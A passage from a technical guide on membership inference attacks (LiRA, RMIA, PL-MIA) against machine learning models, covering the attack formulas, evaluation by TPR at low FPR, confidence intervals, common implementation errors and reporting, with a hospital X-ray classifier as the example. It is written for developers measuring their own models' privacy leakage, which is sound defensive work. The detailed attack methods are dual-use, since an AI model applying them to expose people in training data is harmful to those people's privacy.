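The procedure above is the *online* version of LiRA, so called because an outsider who receives a new record to test must then train new models that include it. The *offline* version uses only OUT models, which the attacker can train in advance. It measures how unusual the target's confidence would be for a model that never saw the record. In the worked example, 5.5 is 2.33 standard deviations above the OUT mean, and only about 1% of OUT models would be that confident.

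The offline version can wrongly treat a high value as evidence of membership. Suppose the IN models for the same X-ray had averaged 9.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A target value of 5.5 would be very strong evidence against membership, because models trained on this X-ray would almost never produce a value that low. The offline score would not change, because it is calculated without the IN models.

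Researchers disagree about how much weaker offline LiRA is than online LiRA. Carlini and colleagues found that the offline attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was at most 20% lower than the online attack's with the same number of models. But Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the published code and got much weaker results. On CIFAR-10, offline LiRA had an AUC of 0.55 with 127 OUT models, compared with 0.72 for online LiRA with 127 IN and 127 OUT models. Niu and colleagues obtained nearly the same figures. Because the offline attack can be this weak, a low score from it is poor evidence of privacy.

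A developer rarely needs the offline version, because all the records to test are available before training begins. It is useful mainly for simulating an outsider who cannot train on the target's records.

### How many queries and how many models

Image models often train on mirrored and shifted copies of each picture. An attacker can query the target with the same kinds of copies and combine the evidence. In the original CIFAR-10 tests, one query per picture gave a TPR of 5.6% at an FPR of 0.1%. Adding the mirror image raised the TPR to 7.5%, and using 18 copies raised it to 8.4%. Using all 162 possible copies did no better than using 18. These queries take little compute compared with training, so a developer should at least include the mirror image if the model trained on mirrored pictures. Many chest X-ray models won't have, because flipping the image moves the heart to the wrong side.

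Training reference models takes much more compute. In the same tests, LiRA improved slowly beyond 64 reference models and got worse quickly with fewer. Attacks on language models may need more. Dodd and colleagues used 64 for images but 127 for GPT-2, and they cite a study in which attacks on GPT-2 were still improving at 256.

The standard deviations are hard to estimate. If the OUT standard deviation in the worked example were 1.0 instead of 1.5, the likelihood ratio would rise from 20 to about 400. An error of that size would not be unusual with four OUT models. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend sharing standard deviations across records when there are fewer than 64 models. The attack still calculates separate means for each record, but uses one standard deviation for all the IN values and another for all the OUT values. With 1,024 models, sharing reduced the TPR from 8.4% to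 7.9%. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) offers a Bayesian estimate as a compromise. It stabilises each record's variance when there are few models and gives the same answer as online LiRA when there are many.

Using normal distributions also lets LiRA target lower FPRs than counting can with the same number of models. An attack that sets each record's threshold by counting OUT losses, as Ye and colleagues do, can't target an FPR below 1/N with N models, so an FPR of 0.1% would take at least 1,000 models. LiRA instead extrapolates into the tail of the distribution, and how well this works depends on how well the normal distribution describes that tail.

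### RMIA

RMIA, the Robust Membership Inference Attack of Zarifzadeh and colleagues, avoids estimating standard deviations altogether. It first measures how much better the target model does on a record than models of its kind usually do. It then compares that improvement with the improvement on other records from the same population. For a record x and a population record z, the pairwise likelihood ratio is

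$$LR(x,z) = \frac{\Pr(x \mid \theta)}{\Pr(x)} \Big/ \frac{\Pr(z \mid \theta)}{\Pr(z)}$$

Here Pr(x | θ) is the probability that the target model θ gives to the correct label of x, and Pr(x) is the average of that probability over the reference models, with equal weight for IN and OUT models. The membership score is the share of population records for which this ratio is at least γ:

$$\text{Score}(x) = \Pr_{z}\big(LR(x,z) \ge \gamma\big)$$

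Suppose the target gives a strange X-ray a probability of 0.92 and the reference models give it 0.40 on average, so the target's probability is higher by a factor of 2.3. For one population X-ray, the target and the reference models both give 0.95, a factor of 1.0, so the pairwise ratio is 2.3 / 1.0 = 2.3. For another, the target gives 0.80 and the reference models give 0.60, a factor of 1.33, so the pairwise ratio is about 1.7. With γ set to 2, as in most of the original experiments, the strange X-ray passes the first comparison and fails the second. If it passes 930 of 1,000 comparisons, its score is 0.93.

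The population records should be non-members of the target model. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that 2,500 of them, a tenth of the training set's size, worked almost as well as 25,000. When γ is 1, a threshold of β on the score gives an expected FPR of 1 − β, so a developer who wants an FPR of 1% can set the threshold at 0.99.

The offline version has no IN models, so it has to estimate Pr(x) from the OUT average:

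$$\Pr(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big((1+a)\Pr(x)_{\text{OUT}} + (1-a)\big)$$

The constant a describes how much training on a record raises a model's confidence in it. The best value was 0.3 for CIFAR-10 but 1 for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. To choose it, the developer uses one reference model to attack another with several values of a, and keeps the value that gives the highest AUC. On CIFAR-10, a bad choice reduced the AUC by up to 5.5 points.

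RMIA's clearest advantage is with very few reference models. On CIFAR-100, it had an AUC of 0.87 with a single OUT model, against 0.69 for offline LiRA. With four models, it identified 7.1% of members at an FPR of 0.01%, against 3.6% for online LiRA. RMIA also did better when the reference models were trained on a different dataset, and when the attacked models were gradient-boosted decision trees, which are common for tabular data.

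With two reference models, offline LiRA was close to random guessing on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 0.54, but online LiRA reached 0.64 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on CIFAR-100. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) therefore overgeneralizes when it repeats the claim that LiRA is close to random guessing with two reference models.

RMIA also discards information. In the worked LiRA example, the average probability over IN and OUT models would be about 90%, so the target's 99.6% is higher by a factor of only 1.1. No probability can exceed 1, which limits this factor for any record that OUT models already classify fairly well. LiRA's logit scale preserves the difference between 99% and 99.9%, and its likelihood ratio also uses the difference in spread between IN and OUT models. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026),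 RMIA was weaker than LiRA on 24 vulnerable records, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.80.

### The pairwise likelihood-ratio attack

In 2026, Niu and colleagues combined LiRA's score with RMIA's comparisons in an attack called PL-MIA. It works as follows:

1. Calculate LiRA's Λ for the record x and for each population record z.
2. Convert each difference into a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large between two non-members:

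$$p(x,z) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Lambda(x)-\Lambda(z)}{s}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and s is √2 times the standard deviation of Λ among the population records.

3. Average tan(π(0.5 − p)) over all the population records. This is the *Cauchy combination*, a standard way to merge many p-values into one score.
4. For a target FPR of α, flag the record if its score is at least tan(π(0.5 − α)).

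A p-value of 0.5 contributes nothing to the average, 0.01 contributes about 32, and 0.0001 contributes about 3,200. A few very strong comparisons can therefore outweigh many weak ones, whereas RMIA gives every passed comparison the same weight, whatever the margin. The threshold is about 32 for an FPR of 1% and 318 for an FPR of 0.1%.

This formula for the threshold is the main addition. LiRA's threshold usually comes from counting false alarms among held-out non-members, and at very low FPRs there are few to count. The hospital's specification, for example, allows only four. PL-MIA needs non-members for its comparisons, but not another set for choosing the threshold. On the three image datasets Niu and colleagues tested, the actual FPR stayed below the target, so the threshold was conservative. The formula doesn't give an exact guarantee, because it assumes that the comparisons are independent,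 and every comparison for a record uses that record's own Λ.

A single threshold limits false alarms only across the population, so it doesn't protect each non-member equally. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) makes this point about LiRA, and it also applies to PL-MIA. The attack by Ye and colleagues that sets a separate threshold for each record limits the false alarm rate for each one, but it needs many models to reach a low rate.

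The comparisons also may not make the attack itself stronger. If every record faces the same population records, PL-MIA's score rises whenever Λ rises, so both rank the records in the same order. Choosing a threshold by counting false alarms would then give the same TPR for both. Niu and colleagues prove a similar result, that adding RMIA-style comparisons leaves LiRA's TPR unchanged when IN and OUT values have equal spread. Their experiments nevertheless show large gains, which may come from other differences between the implementations, such as how they estimate variances. A developer should compare PL-MIA with plain LiRA on the same stored outputs before concluding that it is stronger.

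### Results, then and now

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with eight earlier attacks in 2021. They used two image collections and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text on which they trained a small GPT-2 model. These were the TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%, with 256 reference models:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Best other earlier attack | 2.2% | 7.4% | 1.1% |
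| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

On CIFAR-10, LiRA flagged 84 members for each non-member in a test split evenly between the two. Its overall accuracy was only 63.8%, compared with 59.4% for the loss attack, so a developer looking at accuracy alone would have seen little difference. LiRA's improvement was much smaller on text than on images.

Niu and colleagues provide a more recent comparison. The following are TPRs on CIFAR-100 at a stricter FPR of 0.01%, with half of the reference models IN and half OUT:

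| Reference models | LiRA | RMIA | PL-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 6.1% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 4.3% |
| 32 | 9.9% | 11.5% | 10.3% |
| 64 | 10.7% | 11.8% | 13.2% |
| 254 | 11.6% | 12.7% | 16.8% |

PL-MIA fails with very few models because it estimates a separate variance for each record. Sharing variance estimates across augmented copies of a picture helped, but with four models the TPR was still only 0.7%. Many of the other differences in the table are no larger than the variation between target models, where standard deviations were one to three percentage points. At an FPR of 0.01%, only two or three of the 25,000 non-members can be misclassified as members, so a single picture can change the result.

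Researchers also disagree about which attack performs best when many reference models are available. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, say that RMIA and other newer attacks do not beat LiRA with more than 128 reference models. They cite a comparison at an FPR of 0.1%, where LiRA found substantially more of the vulnerable records. Niu and colleagues found RMIA ahead of LiRA with 254 reference models at an FPR of 0.01%, by 4.4% to 3.3% on CIFAR-10. Both findings can be right, since the ranking may change with the FPR.

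The gap can be much wider on tabular data. Against decision trees up to seven levels deep trained on shopping records, PL-MIA identified 31% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, compared with 23% for RMIA and 4% for LiRA. A hospital that used such a model to predict outcomes from blood tests would badly underestimate the leak if it ran only LiRA.

LiRA, RMIA and PL-MIA can all use the same reference models, so running the second and third attacks takes little extra compute. With fewer than about 32 reference models, RMIA is the best first choice. With 64 or more, the developer should run both LiRA and RMIA, plus PL-MIA if its code is available, and report each result.

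These percentages are poor forecasts for other models. Niu and colleagues trained without data augmentation, and their CIFAR-100 models correctly classified 99.9% of training pictures but only 67% of new ones. Jebreel and Sánchez found that ordinary measures against overfitting made LiRA much weaker while improving the models' accuracy. Starting from a model already trained on other data weakened the attack further.

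### Software and common errors

Two open-source projects contain most of this code. The original LiRA implementation is in the research folder of TensorFlow Privacy, the Google library whose testing module Song and Marn announced. Privacy Meter, from Shokri's research group, contains RMIA and the attacks of Ye and colleagues. Both projects contain more than one attack, so a test record should name the library, the attack, and the attack's version and settings.

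Mistakes in an attack usually make a model look safer than it is, and they can be hard to spot from the AUC. Carlini and colleagues tried several ways of scaling the model's confidence, and all had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.72, but their TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude. Some errors to look for are:

| Error | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating log(1 − p) after the computer has rounded p to 1 | Many records share the same maximum score, and the TPR at low FPRs collapses | Replace 1 − p with the sum of the other classes' probabilities |
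| Fitting normal distributions to losses or probabilities | The AUC looks reasonable but the TPR at low FPRs is poor | Use logit-scaled confidence |
| Estimating separate variances from a few models | Some non-members have enormous scores, and adding models can lower the AUC | Share the variance across records |
| A membership table whose rows don't match the records | IN and OUT means are about equal for every record, and the AUC is near 0.5 | Check that IN models are more confident on average |
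| Leaving the target among its own reference models | Success is implausibly high and falls as the number of models grows | Remove the target before calculating means |
| Training the reference models for longer or on less data than the target | The target's values on non-members are consistently above or below the OUT means | Match the recipe and the amount of data |
| Querying with alterations that the model didn't train on | Extra queries add nothing or weaken the attack | Copy the training augmentation |
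| Leaving on dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training | The same query gives different answers | Switch the model to evaluation mode |
| Using the target's training records as RMIA's population | With γ = 1, the FPR is well below 1 − β | Use only non-members |

The developer can catch several of these errors by rehearsing the attack on the reference models before attacking the target. The developer treats one reference model as the target, attacks it using the others, and then repeats this with a different one. The membership table already lists the training records for every reference model, so the rehearsal requires no further training. If the attack works on the reference models but fails on the real target, the developer should check for a mismatch in the recipe before concluding that the target leaks less.

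## Measuring the risk of the whole model

An attack gives the developer a membership score for every record. To judge the model as a whole, or to compare two versions of it, the developer must summarize those scores in a few figures. Most researchers once used overall accuracy or AUC, but most now report the TPR at a low FPR.

### Why accuracy and AUC gave way to TPR at low FPR

Carlini and colleagues argued for the change by comparing two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a particular 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have an overall accuracy of 50.05%. But on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, attack A identifies about ten members with certainty, while none of attack B's individual answers is reliable.

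Accuracy hides this difference because it averages over everyone. It also weighs missed members and false alarms equally, although an attacker who wants to expose somebody loses little by missing other people. AUC has a similar problem, because more than half of its value typically comes from thresholds with an FPR above 50%, where the attack flags most non-members.

Real attacks show the same pattern. An attack by Long and colleagues makes confident guesses only about unusual pictures. On CIFAR-10 it was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the loss attack, but at an FPR of 0.1% it identified 2.2% of members and the loss attack identified none. In tests by Jebreel and Sánchez, a single loss threshold had a higher AUC than offline LiRA (0.60 against 0.56), but at an FPR of 0.1% it identified 0.1% of members, while offline LiRA identified 3.3%.

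The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. Carlini and colleagues found that AUC rose with the gap between training and test accuracy, which was 10 points for their CIFAR-10 models and 35 points for their ImageNet models. But the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack at low FPRs.

A low FPR isn't the right focus for every purpose. Chen and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to remove unauthorised records from a training set. Missing an unauthorised record is worse than checking a few extra, so they suggest measuring how many non-members the attack correctly identifies while missing only 0.1% of members. Where both errors are about equally serious, they recommend measuring accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members.

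### Reading the curve on logarithmic axes

On linear axes, every FPR below 1% falls within the leftmost hundredth of the ROC plot. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) criticizes most papers on membership attacks for drawing the curve this way, because readers can't find the points where an attack flags few records but is usually right. Logarithmic axes give every factor of ten the same width, so the range from 0.01% to 0.1% takes up as much room as the range from 10% to 100%.

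Random guessing still produces a straight diagonal, and the height of the curve above it shows how many times larger the TPR is than the FPR. On CIFAR-10, LiRA has a TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%, so its curve is a factor of 84 above the diagonal at that point.

The curve's slope also shows whether a stricter threshold makes the attack's guesses more reliable. If the curve runs parallel to the diagonal towards the left, a stricter threshold removes correct guesses and false alarms in the same proportion, so the remaining guesses are no more reliable. If the curve flattens, a stricter threshold removes false alarms but keeps most of the correctly identified members, which means the attack identifies some members with high confidence. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the curve drops off the bottom of the plot at any FPR where the attack identifies no members.

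The far left of the curve should be read with caution. In a test with 25,000 non-members, a single false alarm is an FPR of 0.004%. Carlini and colleagues also report a TPR of 2.2% at an FPR of 0.001%, and in a test of that size, staying at or below that rate would mean no false alarms at all. The TPR would then be the share of members that score higher than every non-member, and one unusual non-member could change it.

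### How many non-members a low FPR needs

With 10,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% rests on ten false alarms. Another 10,000 non-members might easily have produced six or fifteen at the same threshold. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval to express this kind of uncertainty for the TPR, and it works equally well for the FPR. If the attack flags k records out of n, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from

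$$B(0.025;\; k,\; n-k+1) \quad\text{to}\quad B(0.975;\; k+1,\; n-k)$$

where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q. Most statistics packages include this function. For an observed FPR of 0.1%, it gives:

| Non-members | False alarms | 95% interval for the true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.03% to 0.26% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
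| 25,000 | 25 | 0.06% to 0.15% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

Seeing no false alarms doesn't make the FPR zero. With none among 10,000 non-members, the true rate could still be as high as 0.04%.

The TPR usually has a narrower interval because it is calculated from more records. If the attack correctly identifies 400 of 10,000 members, the interval is 3.6% to 4.4%. But this calculation assumes a fixed threshold and independent records. The scores also all come from one target model, which may leak more or less than others trained in the same way. Jebreel and Sánchez attacked 256 CIFAR-10 models and found an average TPR of 10.3% at an FPR of 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.56 percentage points between models. With 25,000 members, counting error alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.19 points. When they trained the models with stronger measures against overfitting, the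 average TPR fell to 2.7%, but the standard deviation was 0.68 points, nearly seven times the counting error. Part of this variation comes from the thresholds, each of which was set using about 25 false alarms.

An interval from one model understates how much the result would change if the developer trained the model again. To measure that variation without further training, the developer can use each reference model in turn as the target, as Jebreel and Sánchez did. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* repeats each attack ten times with new training sets for the reference models, which also captures the variation in the attack.

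*LeakBoost* (2026) suggests the *partial AUC* as a steadier measure to report alongside the TPR at a single FPR. The partial AUC is the area under only the low-FPR part of the ROC curve. It depends less on exactly where one threshold falls, but it is still estimated from the same few false positives.

When the TPR is small, it may also be unclear whether the model leaks at all. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) describes a test for the staff who decide whether a model may leave a secure research environment. The test gives the probability that picking the same number of records at random would catch at least as many members as the attack did. The hospital classifier described earlier has 10,000 members and 4,000 non-members in the half used for measurement. If a threshold flags 20 members and 4 non-members, the TPR is twice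 the FPR, but random picks would do at least as well about 14% of the time. If it flags 30 members and the same 4 non-members, that falls to about 2%. The test helps staff judge whether the model leaks, but they still need the intervals to judge how much.

### Precision and base rates

An attack's precision depends on the *base rate* π, the share of members among the attacker's candidates:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

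Early papers mostly tested attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, so their precision figures were for a base rate of 50%. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argued that members are often a small fraction of the candidates and proposed measuring precision at lower base rates.

If an attack has a TPR of 4% at an FPR of 0.1% and half the candidates are members, its precision (the share of flagged people who are members) is about 98%. Precision falls to 82% if 10% of the candidates are members, and to 29% if 1% are. Uncertainty in the FPR matters much more when members are rare. If the 0.1% came from ten false alarms and 1% of the candidates are members, the precision could be from about 18% to 46%, even if the TPR were known exactly.

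The base rate depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose the hospital trained on 20,000 patients in a city of two million. An attacker with X-rays of random residents faces a base rate of 1%. An attacker who knows that a person is among the hospital's 30,000 patients with X-rays faces a base rate of 67% and has a precision of about 99%. A developer can't know in advance what an attacker will know, so it makes sense to report precision at several base rates.

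Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, treat an attack as reliable only if its precision is at least 95% at a base rate of 10%. At lower precision, they argue, a flagged person can plausibly deny having been in the data. To meet this standard, the TPR must be at least 171 times the FPR. At a base rate of 1%, the same precision requires a TPR at least 1,881 times the FPR, so an attack with an FPR of 0.1% would fall short even if its TPR were 100%.

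This standard suits an attacker who has to prove that someone was in the training data, but it suits other attackers less well. If a model was trained only on cancer patients, an attack that raises the probability of someone's membership from 1% to 29% reveals a lot about that person's health, even though most of the people it flags were not in the data. Jebreel and Sánchez accept that moderate precision can still give an attacker a list of people to investigate.

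### When the attacker has to guess the threshold

In attack mode, the threshold has to come from reference models, and it may not give the same FPR on the target. Jebreel and Sánchez tested this for online LiRA on CIFAR-10. They calculated the threshold that gave each reference model an FPR of 0.1% and applied the median to the target:

| Training of the target | TPR | Actual FPR | Precision at a base rate of 10% | Precision at a base rate of 1% |
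|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA experiments | 10.2% | 0.10% | 92% | 51% |
| More measures against overfitting | 2.8% | 0.19% | 73% | 22% |
| The same, starting from a model trained on other pictures | 0.56% | 0.11% | 37% | 5% |

The FPR in the middle row averaged 0.19%, but its standard deviation was 0.87 points, so the borrowed threshold failed badly on some models. Much of this error came from estimating a separate variance for each record. When LiRA shared variances across records, the actual FPR was 0.10% with a standard deviation of 0.03 points, and the TPR rose to 3.5%. Carlini and colleagues recommended sharing variances when there are fewer than 64 reference models, but in these tests it helped even with 256. A developer whose model generalises well should therefore try both versions, regardless of the number of reference models.

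At stricter thresholds, the developer's own figures can overstate an attack's precision. Jebreel and Sánchez also aimed for an FPR of 0.001%, which allows no false alarms among about 25,000 non-members. Thresholds set on the target's own data therefore gave a precision of 100% at every base rate, but the true FPR could have been as high as 0.015%. At that FPR and a base rate of 1%, precision would be only about 15% for the models with more measures against overfitting, on which the attack had a TPR of 0.25%.

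### Reference models that share a pool

Reference models trained on samples from one limited pool vary too little, which makes the measured risk too high. Jälkö and colleagues propose a correction from survey sampling theory.

The simplest thing a model could learn is the average of some quantity over its N training records. Let S² be the variance of that quantity in a pool of N₊ records. Two records drawn without replacement have a covariance of −S²/N₊, because taking a high value leaves fewer high values to draw. Adding up the variances and covariances gives

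$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{S^2}{N}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N_+}\right)$$

Fresh draws from an unlimited population would give a variance of S²/N, so drawing from the pool multiplies the variance by f = 1 − N/N₊. When N equals N₊, every model trains on the same records and the average doesn't vary. A neural network's confidence is more complicated than an average, so the factor is only approximate for LiRA.

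To see what this does to the AUC, suppose that a record's logit-scaled confidence follows one normal distribution across IN models and another across OUT models. The AUC is the probability that a random IN value exceeds a random OUT value. The difference between the two values is also normal. Its mean m is μ_in − μ_out and its variance v is σ²_in + σ²_out, so

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}\right)$$

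where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Shrinking both variances by f divides the bottom of the fraction by 1/√f, which means multiplying the whole fraction by 1/√f. A true AUC of 0.84 corresponds to a fraction of 0.994. When each model trains on half the pool, this becomes 1.41, and the AUC reads 0.92. The hospital's reference models train on 20,000 of 28,000 patients, which makes f about 0.29, and there the same AUC would read 0.97.

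The simple correction divides both variances by f. The X-ray in the LiRA example had an IN mean of 6.0 and an OUT mean of 2.0, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.5. Its AUC is 0.99 before correction and, if the reference models each used half the pool, 0.94 after.

Correcting a TPR takes one more step, because the target models come from the same pool and vary too little as well. The developer moves each observed value S away from the mean of its own group:

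$$S' = \mu_y + \frac{S-\mu_y}{\sqrt{f}}$$

Here y indicates whether the record was in that model's training data. An attacker doesn't know y, so this step is only for evaluation.

The *decomposed* correction separates the variation that comes from the choice of records from the rest, which the pool doesn't shrink:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}} = f\,\sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \sigma^2_{\text{other}}$$

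The developer trains models at two sampling fractions, keeping N the same and changing the size of the pool, and then solves for the data part and the other part of the variance. Suppose the observed variance is 1.8 when the sampling fraction f is 0.8, and 1.4 when f is 0.4. The data part is then (1.8 − 1.4)/(0.8 − 0.4) = 1.0, the other part is 1.8 − 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.0, and the full variance is 2.0. The simple correction at f = 0.4 would have given 3.5 and made the model look much safer than it is.

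Jälkö and colleagues tested both corrections on 100 records from each of two datasets. They fine-tuned an image model on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images, and used TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, to predict incomes in the Adult census data. For comparison, they trained models on fresh draws from a much larger dataset. The uncorrected AUC was too high on both datasets, and the error grew with the sampling fraction. On PatchCamelyon, both corrections brought the AUC close to the comparison value. On Adult, the simple correction made the AUC too low at large fractions, while the decomposed correction generally stayed closer to the comparison value.

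In an earlier experiment, Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked equally well when its reference models trained on data that didn't overlap with the target's. This result doesn't rule out an effect from a shared pool, because each of those models used 50,000 of about 270,000 pictures, so f was about 0.8 and the expected bias was modest.

The uncorrected TPR still accurately measures the share of members that the attack identified for this particular model. The corrected TPR estimates how well the attack would do if the developer and the attacker drew new data. A developer should report both and label them clearly.

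### One threshold for every record

Measuring a very low FPR separately for each record takes too many models to be practical. Most evaluations instead pool the scores of many records, often from several target models, and apply one threshold to all of them. Jälkö and colleagues show that the pooled FPR is the average of the records' individual FPRs, because drawing a random non-member score from the pool amounts to drawing a record and then a model. An individual record's FPR can be far above or below this average.

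Suppose that every patient's IN and OUT values have a standard deviation of 1. For 90% of patients, training raises the mean by only 0.2. For the other 10%, it raises the mean by 2. The attacker flags anyone whose LiRA score Λ is above 3. The table compares this with an attack that gives every patient the same FPR:

| | Typical patients (90%) | Exposed patients (10%) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
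| FPR with one LiRA threshold | 0% | 0.62% | 0.062% |
| TPR with one LiRA threshold | 0% | 31% | 3.1% |
| FPR when equal for everyone | 0.062% | 0.062% | 0.062% |
| TPR when equal for everyone | 0.12% | 11% | 1.2% |

A typical patient never reaches a score of 3, so all the false positives come from the exposed group, whose FPR is ten times the reported figure. The pooled TPR is more than twice the average TPR the attack would have if everyone had the same FPR.

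Jälkö and colleagues correct this by rescaling each value before pooling:

$$z = \text{sign}(\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}})\cdot\frac{\phi-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}}$$

Every record's OUT values now have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are normally distributed, a threshold of 3.09 gives each record an FPR of 0.1%. Offline LiRA does nearly the same thing, but it doesn't allow for the rare cases where training on a record lowers the model's confidence on it. The rescaled score ignores the IN standard deviation, so it loses some power when IN and OUT values have different spreads.

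They tested the method on Adult and on image models fine-tuned on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. To find the correct TPRs, they trained 4,096 models and measured each record separately at an FPR of 1%. Simple pooling overestimated the average TPRs, while the rescaled scores came close to the correct values with only 64 reference models. Also correcting for the limited pool lowered all the estimates but did not change the pattern.

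Jälkö and colleagues describe simple pooling as an overestimate, which is true of the average person's exposure at a fixed chance of a false accusation. But the pooled TPR correctly measures the success of an attacker who scans a whole population to find the most members for a given number of false alarms, because the best way to do that is to concentrate on the exposed group. Both measures are averages, so either can hide individuals whom an attacker could identify almost every time.

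### Attacks with similar scores flag different members

Two attacks can have the same TPR but catch different members. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran seven attacks against the same target models, repeating each one six times with different random seeds. They measured agreement between runs with the *Jaccard index*, the number of members that both runs caught divided by the number that at least one caught. If two runs catch the same number of members, an index of 0.4 means that each run caught 57% of the members the other caught.

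At an FPR of 10%, runs of the same attack had an average index below 0.4, except for the loss attack, which gives the same answer every time because it involves no randomness. Most of the disagreement between runs came from how each one divided the data among its reference models. The reference models' starting weights made little difference, and training more of the models reduced the disagreement only slightly.

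Different attacks agreed even less. When the researchers kept only the members that all six runs of an attack had caught, most pairs of attacks had an index below 0.1. Agreement fell further at lower FPRs. For most attacks, fewer than 50 of the 15,000 members were caught in every run at an FPR of 1%.

Jebreel and Sánchez found similar instability after retraining everything, including the targets. They repeated the whole LiRA experiment 12 times and listed the pictures the attack detected in at least one model per repeat. At an FPR of 0.1%, any two lists had an index of about 0.52 on average, but only 15% of the pictures that appeared on at least one list appeared on all 12. The model-level TPR varied much less than the lists, so a developer can trust the TPR more than the list of detected pictures. Ranking pictures by their LiRA scores also gave steadier results than applying a strict threshold.

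Wang and colleagues argue that a test with one run of one attack misses members whom another run would expose. They therefore combined several runs of four attacks: LiRA, the attack by Ye and colleagues that sets a separate threshold for each record, one that subtracts a reference model's loss from the target's, and one that follows how the loss changes during a simulated training run. The combined attack flags a record if any of the four attacks does. Within each attack, they tried three rules for when its six runs count as flagging the record. These were the TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%:

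| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single run of one attack | 1.0% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| Combined, any run flags the record | 2.5% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| Combined, most runs flag the record | 5.6% | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| Combined, all runs flag the record | 5.0% | 28.0% | 0.9% |

Requiring the runs to agree helps because a non-member that scores high by chance in one run rarely does so in the others. Each run can then use a looser threshold and still reach the same final false positive rate (FPR).

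These gains may be smaller over a stronger baseline. The study used only 20 reference models for LiRA, whose single-run TPR on CIFAR-10 was 0.5%. Carlini and colleagues reached 8.4% with 256 reference models, although against different target models. One attack with more reference models may therefore achieve some of the combination's gains, but the study doesn't compare the two using the same amount of compute.

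Combining attacks that share reference models takes little extra compute. LiRA and the attack by Ye and colleagues used the same 20 models, and together they caught about twice as many members as either alone. Using all four attacks took more, about 3,500 minutes of GPU time for six runs of each, but three runs reached the same TPR of 5% on CIFAR-10 in about half that time. A developer who tries several combinations should choose one using half the records and report its result on the other half, because the best of many attempts will look good partly by luck.

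### What a model-level report should state

A TPR means little without the attack, the sample sizes and the variation behind it. A report on the hospital's pneumonia classifier might contain the following, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack | Online LiRA with shared variances, combining each patient's X-rays into one score |
| Reference models | 128, with the target's recipe, each trained on 20,000 of 28,000 patients |
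| Records measured | 10,000 members and 4,000 non-members, none of them used to set thresholds |
| Result at an FPR of 1% | 40 false alarms (interval 0.7% to 1.4%); TPR 6.0% (5.5% to 6.5%) |
| Result at an FPR of 0.1% | 4 false alarms (0.03% to 0.26%); TPR 1.6% (1.4% to 1.9%) |
| Precision at an FPR of 0.1% | 94%, 64% and 14% at base rates of 50%, 10% and 1%; the last could be 6% to 37% given the uncertain FPR |
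| Average AUC per patient | 0.62, or 0.56 after the simple correction for a limited pool |
| Repeated runs | With 20 reference models as targets in turn, the TPR at an FPR of 1% averaged 5.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points |
| Other attacks | RMIA on the same reference models had a TPR of 5.2% at an FPR of 1%; Jaccard index with LiRA's list 0.35 |
| Curve | Full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, with a mark at ten false alarms |

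The repeated runs matter most when the developer compares two versions of a model. A drop in TPR from 6.0% to 5.5%, for example, is smaller than the variation between models trained in the same way, so the developer would need to train several models of each version before concluding that the new one leaks less.

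## Finding the training records most at risk

The invented report on the pneumonia classifier gives a TPR of 1.6% at an FPR of 0.1%. That could mean an attacker has a 1.6% chance of identifying each patient, or that the attacker identifies 1.6% of patients almost every time and the rest almost never. A low average risk doesn't help the patients who are easy to identify. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Moritz Knolle says that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning". The Technical University of Munich's announcement *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) gives his example of someone who recovered from cancer years ago and now applies for supplementary health insurance. If the insurer learns that this person's data trained a tumour model, it may charge more and never say why.

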